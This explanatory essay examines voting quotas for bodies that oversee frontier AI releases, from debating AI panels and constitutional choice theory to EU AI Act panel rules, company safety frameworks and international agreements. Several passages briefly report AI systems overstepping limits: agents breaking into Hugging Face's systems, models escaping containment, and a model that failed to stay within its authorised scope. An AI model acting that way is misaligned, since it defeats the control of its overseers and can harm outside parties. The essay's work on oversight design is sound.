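In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li found that most of the benefit of AI panels on seven sets of test questions came from asking several copies and taking the majority answer, without discussion. They explain this with a model in which each copy shifts towards the answers it hears in proportion to how common they are, so right and wrong answers spread equally well. In this model, a round of debate may make any one copy more or less likely to be right, but on average its chance of being right does not change.

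That conclusion assumes that the copies count answers without judging the reasons for them. When participants can recognise a good argument, a correct minority can persuade the rest. Choi and colleagues improved debate results by making copies more likely to keep correct answers. The model's ability also seems to matter. Pokharel and colleagues found that a larger, newer model became more accurate over several rounds, while a smaller, older one stopped improving or got worse.

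The experiments by Kaesberg and colleagues had results broadly similar to Choi's. On the multi-step questions, adding copies tended to raise accuracy and adding rounds before the vote tended to lower it slightly, though both trends were noisy. When each copy wrote its own answer before seeing the others', accuracy rose by three to five points. When the copies also communicated only by seeing each other's previous answers, it rose by about seven. Telling them to be more critical helped much less. These results support having overseers write down their views before they speak, which also guards against correlated errors on a human panel.

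Kaesberg found that showing the copies who had proposed each answer made no measurable difference to accuracy, although the votes themselves stayed anonymous. But a copy reviewing the final answer was much less likely to object if it had seen the discussion. On the multi-step questions, the share of answers that reviewers challenged fell from around 70 per cent to around 10 per cent. The reviewers may have been persuaded by good reasons in the discussion, or they may have gone along with it because the others agreed. A panel that wants an independent check could ask the reviewer for a verdict before showing it the transcript.

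### What questions with known answers can show

Tests like these are good for finding faults in a procedure because researchers can keep the questions fixed, change only the rule and count the mistakes. Nobody can do that with real decisions to release a model. Researchers have used them to find rules that often end in ties, copies that agree too readily, and a fallback that hands the decision to whoever spoke first. A group that plans to use AI overseers should run such tests first.

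The scores are much weaker evidence of which rule would make a panel safer. A wrong answer in a quiz loses one point whichever way it is wrong, so the scores don't reflect the loss ratio, which determines the right quota. The copies have no employer, no reputation to protect and no private reason to prefer one answer, so the tests don't show what happens when members mislead each other. The questions also have known answers, whereas overseers disagree partly about values and may never learn whether a model they held back was safe. Finally, the models in the largest comparison are far weaker than the ones overseers could use today, and the differences between rules already changed when the researchers switched from the small version to the large one.

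A more relevant test would give panels realistic safety cases, some with a serious flaw planted by the organisers. The organisers could penalise missing a flaw 20 times as heavily as rejecting a sound case, show some of the evidence to only one or two members, and reward one member for every release. They would still know the right answers, and could also see whether the member who found the flaw spoke up and whether the others listened when they already had enough votes without her.

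## Who chooses the voting rule, and when

Suppose the nine overseers split five to four for release on Thursday evening and then find that their charter doesn't say how many votes a release needs. Five votes would be enough to release the model if the quota were five, but not if it were six, so the five will probably find good arguments for a simple majority and the four for a supermajority. The panel could vote on the rule, but it would need a quota for that vote too.

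If the charter sets a quota and members can change it with the same number of votes, a vote on the rule makes no difference at this stage, as Barberà and Jackson (2004) explain in *Choosing How to Choose*. If the quota is six, the five members who favor release want to lower it but are one vote short, just as they are for the release itself. If it is five, they can outvote the four who want to raise it.

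The power to change a voting rule matters when changing it takes fewer votes than the decisions it governs. Until 2000, California required two thirds of voters to approve school bonds, but a simple majority could change that requirement. Proposition 39 then lowered it to 55 per cent, although the proposition itself passed with only 53.4 per cent. Similarly, a panel that needs six votes to release a model but only five to amend its charter effectively needs five for a release.

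### Choosing before anyone knows the case

The standard answer is to choose the rule before members know which side of a decision they will be on. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed this idea in "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions," a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine someone who expects a long series of group decisions, can't predict when she will win or lose, and faces two kinds of costs.

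The quota, or number of votes needed for a decision, affects each member in two ways. Raising it reduces the harm she suffers from decisions others make against her wishes, and unanimity eliminates that harm because she can block anything. Raising it also increases the time and effort needed to reach a decision, and the value lost when the group fails to reach agreements. This second effect grows most steeply near unanimity, because members gain more from being stubborn. If five votes out of nine are enough, the others can replace a member who asks too much for his vote, but if all nine must agree, they need him.

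The best quota minimizes the expected harm to members from releases they oppose plus the work of deciding. In the table, each member is equally likely to support or oppose a proposed release, independently of the others, and a release she opposes is as bad for her as losing 100 days of work. The figures for the work of deciding are invented.

| Votes needed | Expected cost of being overruled | Cost of deciding | Total |
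|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43 | 1 | 44 |
| 5 | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| 7 | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 30 | 30 |
| 9 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Six votes is the best quota here. If an unwanted release meant losing only 20 days, the best quota would be five, and if it meant losing 200 days, seven. A member who cared only about the time and effort of deciding would prefer a dictator, as Buchanan and Tullock point out in another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*. They argue that a simple majority would be the best quota only by coincidence, unless the effort of deciding or the harm from unwanted decisions changed abruptly at the halfway point.

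The model explains why a quota can be too high even for someone who fears being overruled. It is less useful for choosing an exact quota, since a panel would struggle to measure either cost. In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, Rae (1969) also doubts that the two costs can be added on a single scale.

The argument for choosing early depends on members being uncertain about their future positions. Buchanan and Tullock compare them to players who agree on the rules of a game before they know which rules will help them. To design a rule for her own benefit, a member would have to predict which issues will come up and how they will turn out, and then persuade everyone else to accept the rule. But Buchanan and Tullock concede that the argument fails where people can foresee permanent coalitions. Even before a case arises, a developer's appointee may know that he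 will favour most releases, and a member who thinks the whole industry reckless may know that she will oppose them. Choosing early would work better if the people who write the charter didn't know who will sit on the panel.

### The case for a simple majority, and its condition

Rae, a political scientist, also imagines a member who doesn't know how she will vote, but he asks only how often she will get her way. She is disappointed when a change she opposes passes or a change she supports fails. Rae argued that a simple majority makes disappointment as rare as possible, and Michael Taylor gave a general proof. If each of the nine is equally likely to vote for or against a change, each is disappointed 36 per cent of the time with a quota of five, 39 per cent with six and 50 per cent with nine.

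Majority rule disappoints the fewest people in every vote because it sides with the larger group, so it also disappoints the fewest on average. This holds even if some members are much more likely than others to favour change.

The Rae-Taylor result counts every disappointment equally. Suppose instead that each member minds an unwanted release *w* times as much as an unwanted pause. If the vote is five to four for release, releasing the model disappoints four members, with a total weight of 4*w*, and pausing disappoints five, with a total weight of 5. Release is better only if *w* is below 1.25. This limit rises to 2 with six votes for release, 3.5 with seven, and 8 with eight. If *w* is above 8, the panel should release a model only when all nine members agree. Schmitz and Tröger (2010) note in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* that any supermajority can be the best rule when stakes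 are unequal in this way.

A simple majority rule can be worse for everyone even when neither option has higher stakes in advance. This can happen if members of a narrow majority tend to care less about the result than the minority does. All members might then do better, on average, with a rule that settles close votes by a coin toss.

The Rae-Taylor approach requires unanimity at a ratio of 20, whereas the earlier quota calculation required six votes for a loss ratio of 20. The results differ because the earlier calculation treated a vote for release as evidence that the model was safe, so six such votes made an accident unlikely. The Rae-Taylor approach treats a vote only as an expression of what a member wants, so it suits conflicts of interest better than disagreements about facts. It also counts only the nine members, although most of the people an accident would hurt have no vote.

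### Rules that would survive their own vote

Barberà and Jackson consider a panel whose members know their general leanings but not yet how they will vote. They call a quota self-stable if the panel would not vote to replace it under that same quota. In their model, as in Rae's, a member cares only about how often she gets her way, and every decision that goes against her counts equally.

Suppose five of the nine members are keen on releases, each with a 90 per cent chance of supporting the next one, and the other four are cautious, each with a 10 per cent chance. A keen member prefers a quota of three. If only two members support a release, they are probably both keen, so she is more likely to be one of the three keen members who don't. If three support it, she is probably one of them. A cautious member prefers a quota of seven for similar reasons. When seven support a release, they are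 probably the five keen members and two of the four cautious ones, which would give her an even chance of being a supporter. There is also a small chance that a keen member dissented and three cautious members support the release, so she is slightly more likely than not to be a supporter.

A quota of five is then not self-stable, because the five keen members have enough votes to lower it to three. Three isn't self-stable either, because the four cautious members could raise it. Quotas of six and seven are self-stable, since five votes can't lower them and four can't raise them. Eight and nine aren't self-stable, because everyone would prefer seven.

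If all nine had the same chance of supporting a release, whatever that chance was, a simple majority would be the only self-stable quota. But some groups have no self-stable quota. Barberà and Jackson give an example with five voters, where three prefer a quota of two, one prefers three and one prefers four. Two voters would raise a quota of two, three would lower a quota of three, and four would lower a quota of four. All five would change a quota of one or five.

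For this reason, Barberà and Jackson separate the quota for ordinary decisions from the quota for changing it. In their model, a simple majority for ordinary decisions is always stable if changing the rule requires unanimity, because some member always objects to raising the quota and some member to lowering it. With an odd number of voters, requiring all but one to agree to a change is also enough, so the panel could use five votes for releases and eight for amendments. In the example, requiring six votes for amendments would protect a quota of five, but not if a sixth member were also keen on releases.

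A stable rule can still be a bad one, and Barberà and Jackson say they don't aim to show which rules are better. In the example, the median of the members' favourite quotas is three. If changing the quota took five votes, it would stay at three, because only four members want to raise it. The panel could then release a dangerous model with six members opposed. A high quota for amendments protects bad rules as well as good ones, so a panel with little experience might want a charter that expires after two or three years unless the members adopt it again.

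### Who chooses the rule for choosing the rule

If members need a rule to choose the quota, they also need a rule to choose that rule, and so on. Buchanan and Tullock recognise this regress and set it aside by assuming that everyone agrees at the first stage. That assumption leaves out what happens if they don't agree. If the nine members must unanimously adopt a charter before any model can leave the laboratory, a member who opposes all releases can block them by refusing to agree to any charter.

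A rule that always selects itself could end the regress. Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, calls such a rule self-selective. Members who know each other's rankings can work out what each rule would select, so they rank the rules by their results. In the panel's first set of rankings over three options, plurality selected deploy, the run-off selected pause and the Borda count selected restrict. If the nine members use each of these rules to choose among the three, each rule selects itself. Plurality, for example, selects itself because the four members who want to deploy give it the most first choices. But if plurality and the run-off are the only candidates, plurality selects the run-off by 5 to 4, because five members prefer a pause to deployment.

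Koray proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship passes this test for every set of rankings and every set of rival rules, if the rule must also treat the options alike and respect unanimous agreement. A later paper, *Self-selective social choice functions*, has the group start with a constitution that excludes inefficient rules, but somebody must adopt that constitution too. Koray's result means that a panel can't justify its voting rule merely by pointing out that the rule would choose itself. It doesn't show that every charter will be unstable, because the test is much stricter than self-stability, which only requires that no rival defeat the existing rule.

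In practice the regress stops when someone with authority adopts a rule. A legislature, a company or the parties to a treaty may write a panel's charter or let the panel write its own, as the EU's panel of AI experts did. The members' reasons for accepting that authority are then also reasons to accept the rule.

### Whether discussion can settle the rule

Overseers who can't agree on a question might still agree, through discussion, on a rule for deciding it. Farrell (2003), in *Beating the system*, describes an argument that deliberation is too slow for everyday decisions but suits the choice of procedures for making them. A reader replying to his post asks why discussion should make a choice of procedure more legitimate than a choice of policy. The challenge is fair, especially on Thursday evening, when choosing the procedure amounts to choosing the policy.

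Dryzek and List's idea of a meta-agreement suggests a more modest role for discussion. The nine might agree that the quota should depend on how much worse an unsafe release is than an unnecessary pause, but still have to vote because they disagree about how much worse it is. Suppose their favourite quotas are 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8. If their preferences are single-peaked along this shared scale, the median, six, wins a majority vote against any other quota. It is also stable as long as changing it takes at least five votes.

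This works only if the members accept the line. A member who thinks the panel has no right to impose a risk on outsiders without their consent may reject every quota on it. The choice of line can also favour one side, since members will set higher quotas if they treat delay as harmless than if they count the patients a useful model could have helped.

The deliberative polls offer a little support for discussing the voting rule early. In those polls, discussion did most to structure preferences on less prominent issues, and List presumes that this was because opinions on them were less entrenched. The voting rule is likely to be a less prominent issue before there is a model to vote on. But the polls were about policies, and no one has shown that the finding extends to voting rules.

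### Different rules for different decisions

A panel that chooses early can also choose more than one rule. Buchanan and Tullock argue that people will want higher quotas for decisions that could severely harm them, such as taking their property, and lower ones for routine business. Their example is towns that ask for the agreement of nearly all the neighbours before changing a plot's permitted use. The United States Supreme Court needs a majority to decide a case but only four of its nine votes to hear one. Rae notes that this low quota causes little difficulty because agreeing to hear one case doesn't prevent the court from hearing another.

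Jean-Jacques Rousseau proposed in 1762 that graver decisions should require closer to unanimous agreement, and that a majority of one vote should be enough for urgent ones. These principles conflict when a decision is both grave and urgent, such as whether to shut down a model that may be helping someone attack a power grid. The more important question for overseers is which mistake would be worse. If leaving the model running would be worse, both the stakes and the urgency favor a low quota for shutting it down.

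The panel's charter might therefore set these quotas.

| Decision | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Open an investigation | 3 |
| Withdraw a model from use | 4 |
| Release a model that runs on the developer's own computers | 6 |
| Publish a model's weights | 7 |

The last three entries in the list fit the earlier quota calculation, with a loss ratio of 20 for withdrawal and ordinary release and 200 for publication. The main advantage of such a list is that members decide how much caution each kind of decision deserves before they know which developer will benefit. The list shouldn't be much longer, because each added category gives members another boundary to argue about.

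One objection is that someone must classify each case. Suppose the developer wants to send the weights to 200 vetted laboratories, and six members are in favour. The proposal passes if it counts as an ordinary release but fails if it counts as publication, which needs seven votes. If the panel classifies cases by simple majority, the six can call it an ordinary release and then approve it without a seventh vote.

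Requiring seven votes to apply the more lenient rule doesn't solve this. If members classify the case according to the result they want, the lenient rule will apply only when at least seven favour release, which is enough for release under the strict rule anyway. The panel would in effect use the strict rule for every disputed case. That may be acceptable for a proposal that falls between two categories, but three members could also impose the strict rule on every ordinary release by disputing its classification.

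The charter should define the categories by facts that someone can check without judging whether the model is safe. It could apply the quota of seven whenever a copy of the weights leaves the developer's control, which would cover the 200 laboratories. A staff member could then classify each proposal when it arrives, before the panel sees the test results or votes. Developers would still design releases to fall just inside the lenient category. Some proposals would fit no category, and the strictest release rule should apply to them until the members amend the charter. People will still dispute classifications, but it is usually much easier to establish whether a file has left a company's computers than whether the model in it is safe.

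## How bodies that oversee frontier AI decide

The nine overseers' vote decides whether a release goes ahead. In real oversight bodies, a group of experts usually votes or gives advice, and then a government office or a chief executive decides. How such a body handles disagreement therefore depends on both how many votes it requires and who is free to ignore the result.

### The EU's panel of 60 experts

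The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office. The Commission announced their appointment to two-year terms on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. Members may not work for an AI provider while they serve, so the panel has no equivalent of the developer's appointee among the nine.

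The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. *Article 90* of the Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, allows the panel to issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk. After an alert, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). It can also classify the model as one with systemic risk, which gives the company extra duties.

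The quotas come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

| Step | Members needed, out of 60 | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a hearing with outside groups | 3 | The chair may ask the secretariat to organise it |
| Request information from a company | 20 | The AI Office grants or refuses the request within two weeks |
| Issue a qualified alert | 31 | The AI Office acts on the alert or closes it within two weeks |
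| Recommend a chair | 31 | The Commission appoints the chair |
| Adopt rules of procedure | 31 | The secretariat must propose the rules and agree to them |

An alert needs the support of a simple majority of all members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If only 40 members take part, 78 per cent of them must support the alert. Without a majority, the default is that the panel sends no alert. This default matters less than it otherwise would because the AI Office can also investigate a model without an alert.

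### Why a question needs fewer votes than an alert

An unnecessary question does less harm than an unnecessary alert. The European Commission's *Recital 163*, part of the Act's preamble, describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations. Answering a question takes company staff some time and may expose trade secrets, but the answer can show whether an alert is needed.

Suppose the panel rates the harm of asking a question at 1, of issuing an alert about a harmless model at 10, and of missing a real danger at 100. Suppose also that the company's answer would settle the matter and that waiting for it adds no harm. If the chance of a real danger is P, the expected harm is 100P if the panel does nothing, 10(1 − P) if it issues an alert at once, and 1 if it asks first. Asking is the best choice whenever P is between 1 and 90 per cent. If the panel could not ask, it should issue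 an alert whenever P is above about 9 per cent. A member who thinks the chance is 3 per cent therefore has good reason to support a question and oppose an alert.

Asking the company first is less attractive if the model is already causing damage while the panel waits. The answer may also not resolve the disagreement, because the company chooses how to describe its own tests.

This explains why the quota for a question should be lower, but it doesn't by itself justify one as low as a third. If the 60 members judged independently and each was right 70 per cent of the time, a vote of 20 for and 40 against would divide the odds that the concern was justified by about 23 million, so the panel would have no reason to ask the question.

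A one-third threshold makes more sense for a panel of specialists, whose members work on subjects as different as cyberattacks, biological weapons and the manipulation of users. A virologist who doesn't support a question about cyberattacks may know too little to judge it, so her missing vote is weak evidence that the question is pointless. The nine-member panel's charter set the same threshold for opening an investigation, which required three members.

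The same argument counts against the quota for alerts. If only 15 members know enough about a subject to recognise a danger, they must persuade 16 others who can't check the claim themselves. Discussion can help those 16 judge how far to trust their colleagues, but a panel that counts every uninformed member as a vote against an alert will miss some dangers that its own specialists have seen.

### Who sees the evidence, and who can refuse

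The regulation makes this problem worse by restricting access to the documents a company hands over. Only the rapporteur (the member in charge of a task) and two contributors may see them. If the documents reveal a danger, at least 28 of the 31 members who vote for an alert must rely on what those three can tell them without breaking confidentiality. The 31 votes may then be based on little more evidence than three votes would be. The Commission has a fair reason to protect trade secrets, but it could let more members read the documents under supervision before a vote.

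Twenty members also can't send a question by themselves. A rapporteur has to make the request, and the members don't choose the rapporteurs. The rapporteur must show that a refusal would prevent the work and that the request is limited to what the work needs. The AI Office may still refuse, with reasons. It has two weeks to decide, starting when it has a complete request, and a request is incomplete while the office is waiting for more details. The same applies to alerts. The European Commission's regulation sets no consequence for a late reply, so an alert does not take effect by default if the office doesn't answer.

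Members may prepare an alert on their own initiative, but they might be unable to get company documents to support it, because a rapporteur can request documents only for an assigned task. If members suspect a danger that nobody has asked the panel to study, they might have to vote on public evidence alone.

By the end of November 2026, the panel had dealt with one urgent matter. The European Commission's page on the panel describes a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies lost control of models, how well people can still monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel then contributed questions to requests the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what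 the companies had changed since. On 23 November the members met in person for the first time and discussed what to work on first.

The Commission describes these as the AI Office's own requests and does not mention an alert, so the panel seems not to have needed 20 votes to get its questions asked. This informal influence works well while the office and the panel want to know the same things. The one-third rule would matter if they disagreed, though the office could still refuse.

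### When silence counts as a vote

The panel's rules of procedure must cover voting, including a silence procedure. Under such a procedure, a proposal usually passes unless a member objects in time. The regulation leaves the details to the panel's rules, which the panel must publish. The European Commission's page, last updated on 5 November 2026, links to the members' declarations but lists no rules of procedure. Outsiders can't tell from the page how long members have to object, or whether an alert could pass by silence procedure.

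These details would matter a great deal on a panel of 60. If each member had a 2 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, about 70 per cent of proposals would meet at least one objection. If silence also counted as support for an alert, members who never opened the message could supply most of the 31 votes. A silence procedure is fine for approving minutes, but an alert should require 31 members to vote yes explicitly.

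The EU's AI Board treats silence differently depending on how it decides. The Board advises on how to apply the AI Act, and its members are representatives of the 27 member states, with one vote each. Under the rules of the European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024), members aim for consensus, meaning that nobody objects. Any member can demand a vote, and a proposal then needs a simple majority of all members, or 14, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. In a written vote, however, a government that doesn't reply by the deadline counts as agreeing.

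Suppose ten governments favour an opinion, seven oppose it and ten don't take part. At a meeting the opinion fails, because it has ten votes and needs 14. In a written vote it passes with 20, because governments that don't reply count as in favour. Governments get at least five working days to reply, and 14 of them can end the written vote and call for a meeting, but the ten that aren't taking part are unlikely to join such a call. The chair and the AI Office choose between a meeting and a written vote, so their choice may determine the result.

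The board endorsed new rules on 18 November 2026, which will apply from a meeting expected in early March 2027. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) highlights that members will elect the chair for two years and does not mention any change to the quotas. The Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that the Act's third advisory body, a forum of companies and civil society groups, also adopted rules in November, but does not give the forum's quotas.

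All three EU bodies are advisory. The Commission decides whether to restrict a model or order its withdrawal, and under the EU treaties it acts by a majority of its members (14 of 27 commissioners). A model that 59 experts consider dangerous can therefore stay on the market if the commissioners disagree.

### Who decides inside the companies

The staff who review a model's safety inside a company usually can't vote on its release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives that review to a Safety Advisory Group of senior employees, who recommend what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the procedure may have changed since.

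A single decider can act quickly and is easy to hold responsible, but needs to know how the advisers voted. On the earlier assumptions about nine independent judges, the chance that the model is unsafe is 9.7 per cent after a five-to-four vote for release and 0.01 per cent after a unanimous one. The decider can't tell these votes apart from a memo that reads only "the group recommends release". A company can easily provide the missing information by having each adviser write down a judgement before the discussion, then sending the chief executive all the judgements and any dissent.

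The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can halt a release even if the framework's thresholds would permit it. This power is in the terms that Delaware's attorney general secured when the company restructured in October 2025. The committee had four members at the time, according to the Associated Press. The number of votes it needs to act does not appear to be public. Unless a company's documents set another rule, Delaware law requires more than half of a committee's members to attend and lets a majority of those present decide. Under that default, if all four members attended, halting a release would take three votes, and a tie would let it go ahead.

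Requiring the committee to approve each release instead would make a large difference. Suppose the chief executive and the four members judge independently, each is right 70 per cent of the time, and the model is released only if the chief executive wants to release it. The prior odds that the model is safe are again 4 to 1, and the loss ratio is 20.

| Committee's role | Safe models released | Unsafe models released | Expected loss |
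|---|---|---|---|
| Three votes can halt a release | 64% | 10.4% | 0.70 |
| A release needs three votes | 46% | 2.5% | 0.54 |

Both rows require the same number of votes, but in the second a split committee blocks the model's release. The real members see much the same evidence as the chief executive, largely because he controls what they get, so both versions would catch fewer unsafe models than the table shows. Another weakness of a committee that can only halt releases is that somebody has to put the matter on its agenda in time.

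The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* left release decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Before going ahead, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with the power to elect board members. If both executives had to agree, this was a unanimity rule, and either could block a release. But people who work together every day may find it hard to veto each other.

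The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor, the new version drops an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. A pause therefore depends less on a preset rule and more on the judgement of whoever is in charge at the time.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has a more cautious default. If a model reaches one of the framework's dangerous capability levels, the company may release it generally only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. The framework names several councils that can review such matters, but it does not specify how many members must agree, or whether they vote at all rather than leaving the chair to sum up their general view.

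### How the pauses of 2026 began and ended

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in August in one kind of training for its latest models, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes halting outside tests of its models' hacking skills and pausing its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause that covered training its most capable models. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

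There appears to be no public record of who made each of these decisions or whether anyone voted. If OpenAI still followed its 2025 framework, its chief executive had the authority to decide, and the board could have overruled him. The pauses do show that companies can stop quickly when nobody has to assemble a majority. The charter of the nine also makes stopping easy by requiring only four votes to withdraw a model.

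According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training after pausing it when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. That is a reasonable requirement, but the company judges its own confidence while losing money each day of the pause. If it needed to be 95 per cent sure that the safeguards work, its estimate could drift up by a few points because staff were tired of waiting, and nobody outside would notice. A company could guard against this by stating on the first day of the pause which tests must succeed before work resumes, and by having someone other than the project's managers check the results.

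### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord has no legal force and seems to let the companies decide how the committees vote.

If a company set no special rule, the ordinary law on committees would apply, and a minority of members could decide. Under Delaware's default rule, a committee of nine can meet with five members present, and three of those five can decide. A company that wanted to require six votes for a risky release would have to write that into its bylaws or the committee's charter. It would also have to say whether the committee approves releases or is only told about them.

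The committee's independence depends on who can replace its members. At Meta, founder Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes through a special class of shares, so he can replace directors who halt a release he wants, however many votes the committee requires for a decision.

An auditor normally reports and does not vote. Its report can still change the result if it goes straight to the committee, because the members then have evidence that the chief executive did not select. Under a stronger arrangement, the auditor still would not vote, but if it found that a safeguard had failed, the release would wait until the committee voted, and the committee would have to vote within, say, ten days.

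### Talks and panels between states

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Two governments that negotiate need unanimity even if they have no written rule, and if they don't agree, each carries on as before. This does little harm to the incident channel, since either government can send a warning without the other's consent, but it is a serious obstacle to a joint pause, which either can block. If a third country joined, it would have a veto too.

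The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. A majority of states could thus appoint the panel's members over the objection of the country where most of the leading developers are based, but could not make that country follow the panel's advice, because most of what the assembly adopts is not binding.

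The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, on the Hugging Face incident, in September. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the findings but does not explain how the 40 members agreed on them. The brief separates what happened in the incident from what might happen with more capable systems. It does not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as a sign that such systems will stay controllable.

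Such wording can help a divided group publish, because a member who expects disaster and one who doubts it can both sign. But governments cannot tell from it whether the experts split 38 to 2 or 20 to 20 on how likely the danger is. The panel could keep the agreed text and add the range of its members' estimates. It could also take care when citing other panels in support. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, also sits on the EU's Scientific Panel, so agreement between those two panels is not fully independent.

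Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, and an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) asks EU leaders to support it. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators coordinate their policies. That board decides by consensus, and its decisions are not legally binding on its members. An AI board that worked the same way might be good at agreeing on testing standards, but it would be poorly suited to stopping a dangerous project, because the country hosting the project could withhold its consent.

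The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction, published a much stricter draft international agreement in 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and track the chips needed for them.

Such a limit would go out of date, because developers keep learning to get more from the same amount of computing. Any such treaty therefore needs one voting quota for lowering the limit and another for raising it. Lowering it should probably take fewer votes, given the earlier argument about unequal errors. With nine member states, for example, four votes might be enough to lower the limit for six months, while raising it might take seven.

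Unlike a panel member, though, a state that loses a vote can leave the treaty and train whatever it likes. If the treaty can't survive without the United States or China, each of them has a veto in practice. Writing that veto into the treaty can be wiser, so that the state can block a decision in the meeting instead of leaving. But a written veto is easier to use, and the other members may come to treat every objection as final. A compromise would let a major power delay a change in the limit for a fixed time and require it to publish its reasons.

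### Votes weighted by stake

Countries that pay for a shared project usually want influence in proportion to what they pay. In 2025 Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, proposed Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. Intelsat was the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite system.

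Under Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964, each member's votes matched its share of the investment. The United States started with 61 per cent, enough to win any simple majority on its own. For a list of important decisions, however, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 points, so the United States needed 73.5 per cent. Britain, the second-largest member, had 8.4 per cent, so the United States needed at least two partners. The other members together had 39 per cent, so they could not pass anything without the United States.

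The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, weakened that veto. It capped any member of the governing board at 40 per cent of the votes. A proposal could pass with either a two-thirds majority of the weighted votes, from at least four members, or the support of all but three members, whatever their weight. A member with 40 per cent could still block the first route alone but needed three allies to block the second.

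Vote weights alone can give a country a veto. Suppose four countries build an AGI project together. A pays 40 per cent of the cost and has 40 per cent of the votes, B has 25 per cent, C has 20 and D has 15.

| Share of votes needed | Countries that can block alone | Smallest groups that can pass a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | none | A with any one other, or B, C and D together |
| 67% | A | A with any two others |
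| 80% | A and B | A and B, with either C or D |

A country has a veto if its share of the votes is larger than 100 per cent minus the quota, even if the agreement never uses the word "veto". With a quota of 67 per cent, a country needs more than 33 per cent to block a decision, so A's 40 per cent is enough. The International Monetary Fund's most important decisions, for example, need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5 per cent, can block them by itself.

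Smaller countries can also misjudge their own influence if they look only at the weights. At 67 per cent, A needs any two of the other three, so B, C and D have equal power although B pays much more than D. If A buys two points from D, A has 42 and D has 13, and A and B can then pass a proposal by themselves with exactly 67. C still has 20 per cent, but its vote now changes the result only when A and D agree and B refuses. A country that is about to join should therefore list the groups that can win without it, and do so again whenever the shares change.

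Weighting votes by money has a practical justification. A country that pays 40 per cent of the cost may refuse to join if three smaller partners can outvote it, and it may then build the system alone with no partners to restrain it. But a country's financial contribution is a poor measure of its judgement about safety, so these weights are unrelated to the earlier ones based on members' accuracy. It is also a poor measure of how much the country stands to lose, because an accident could harm people in countries that paid nothing and have no vote. Also requiring the support of three of the four countries would not help those people, and it would change nothing in this example because every group with 67 per cent of the weighted votes already includes at least three countries.

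A veto's effect on safety, like that of any other quota, depends on the default. If each new stage of training needs 67 per cent of the votes, A alone can stop the work, and so can any two of the other three partners. If training continues until 67 per cent vote to stop it, A can keep it running even when the other three all vote to stop.
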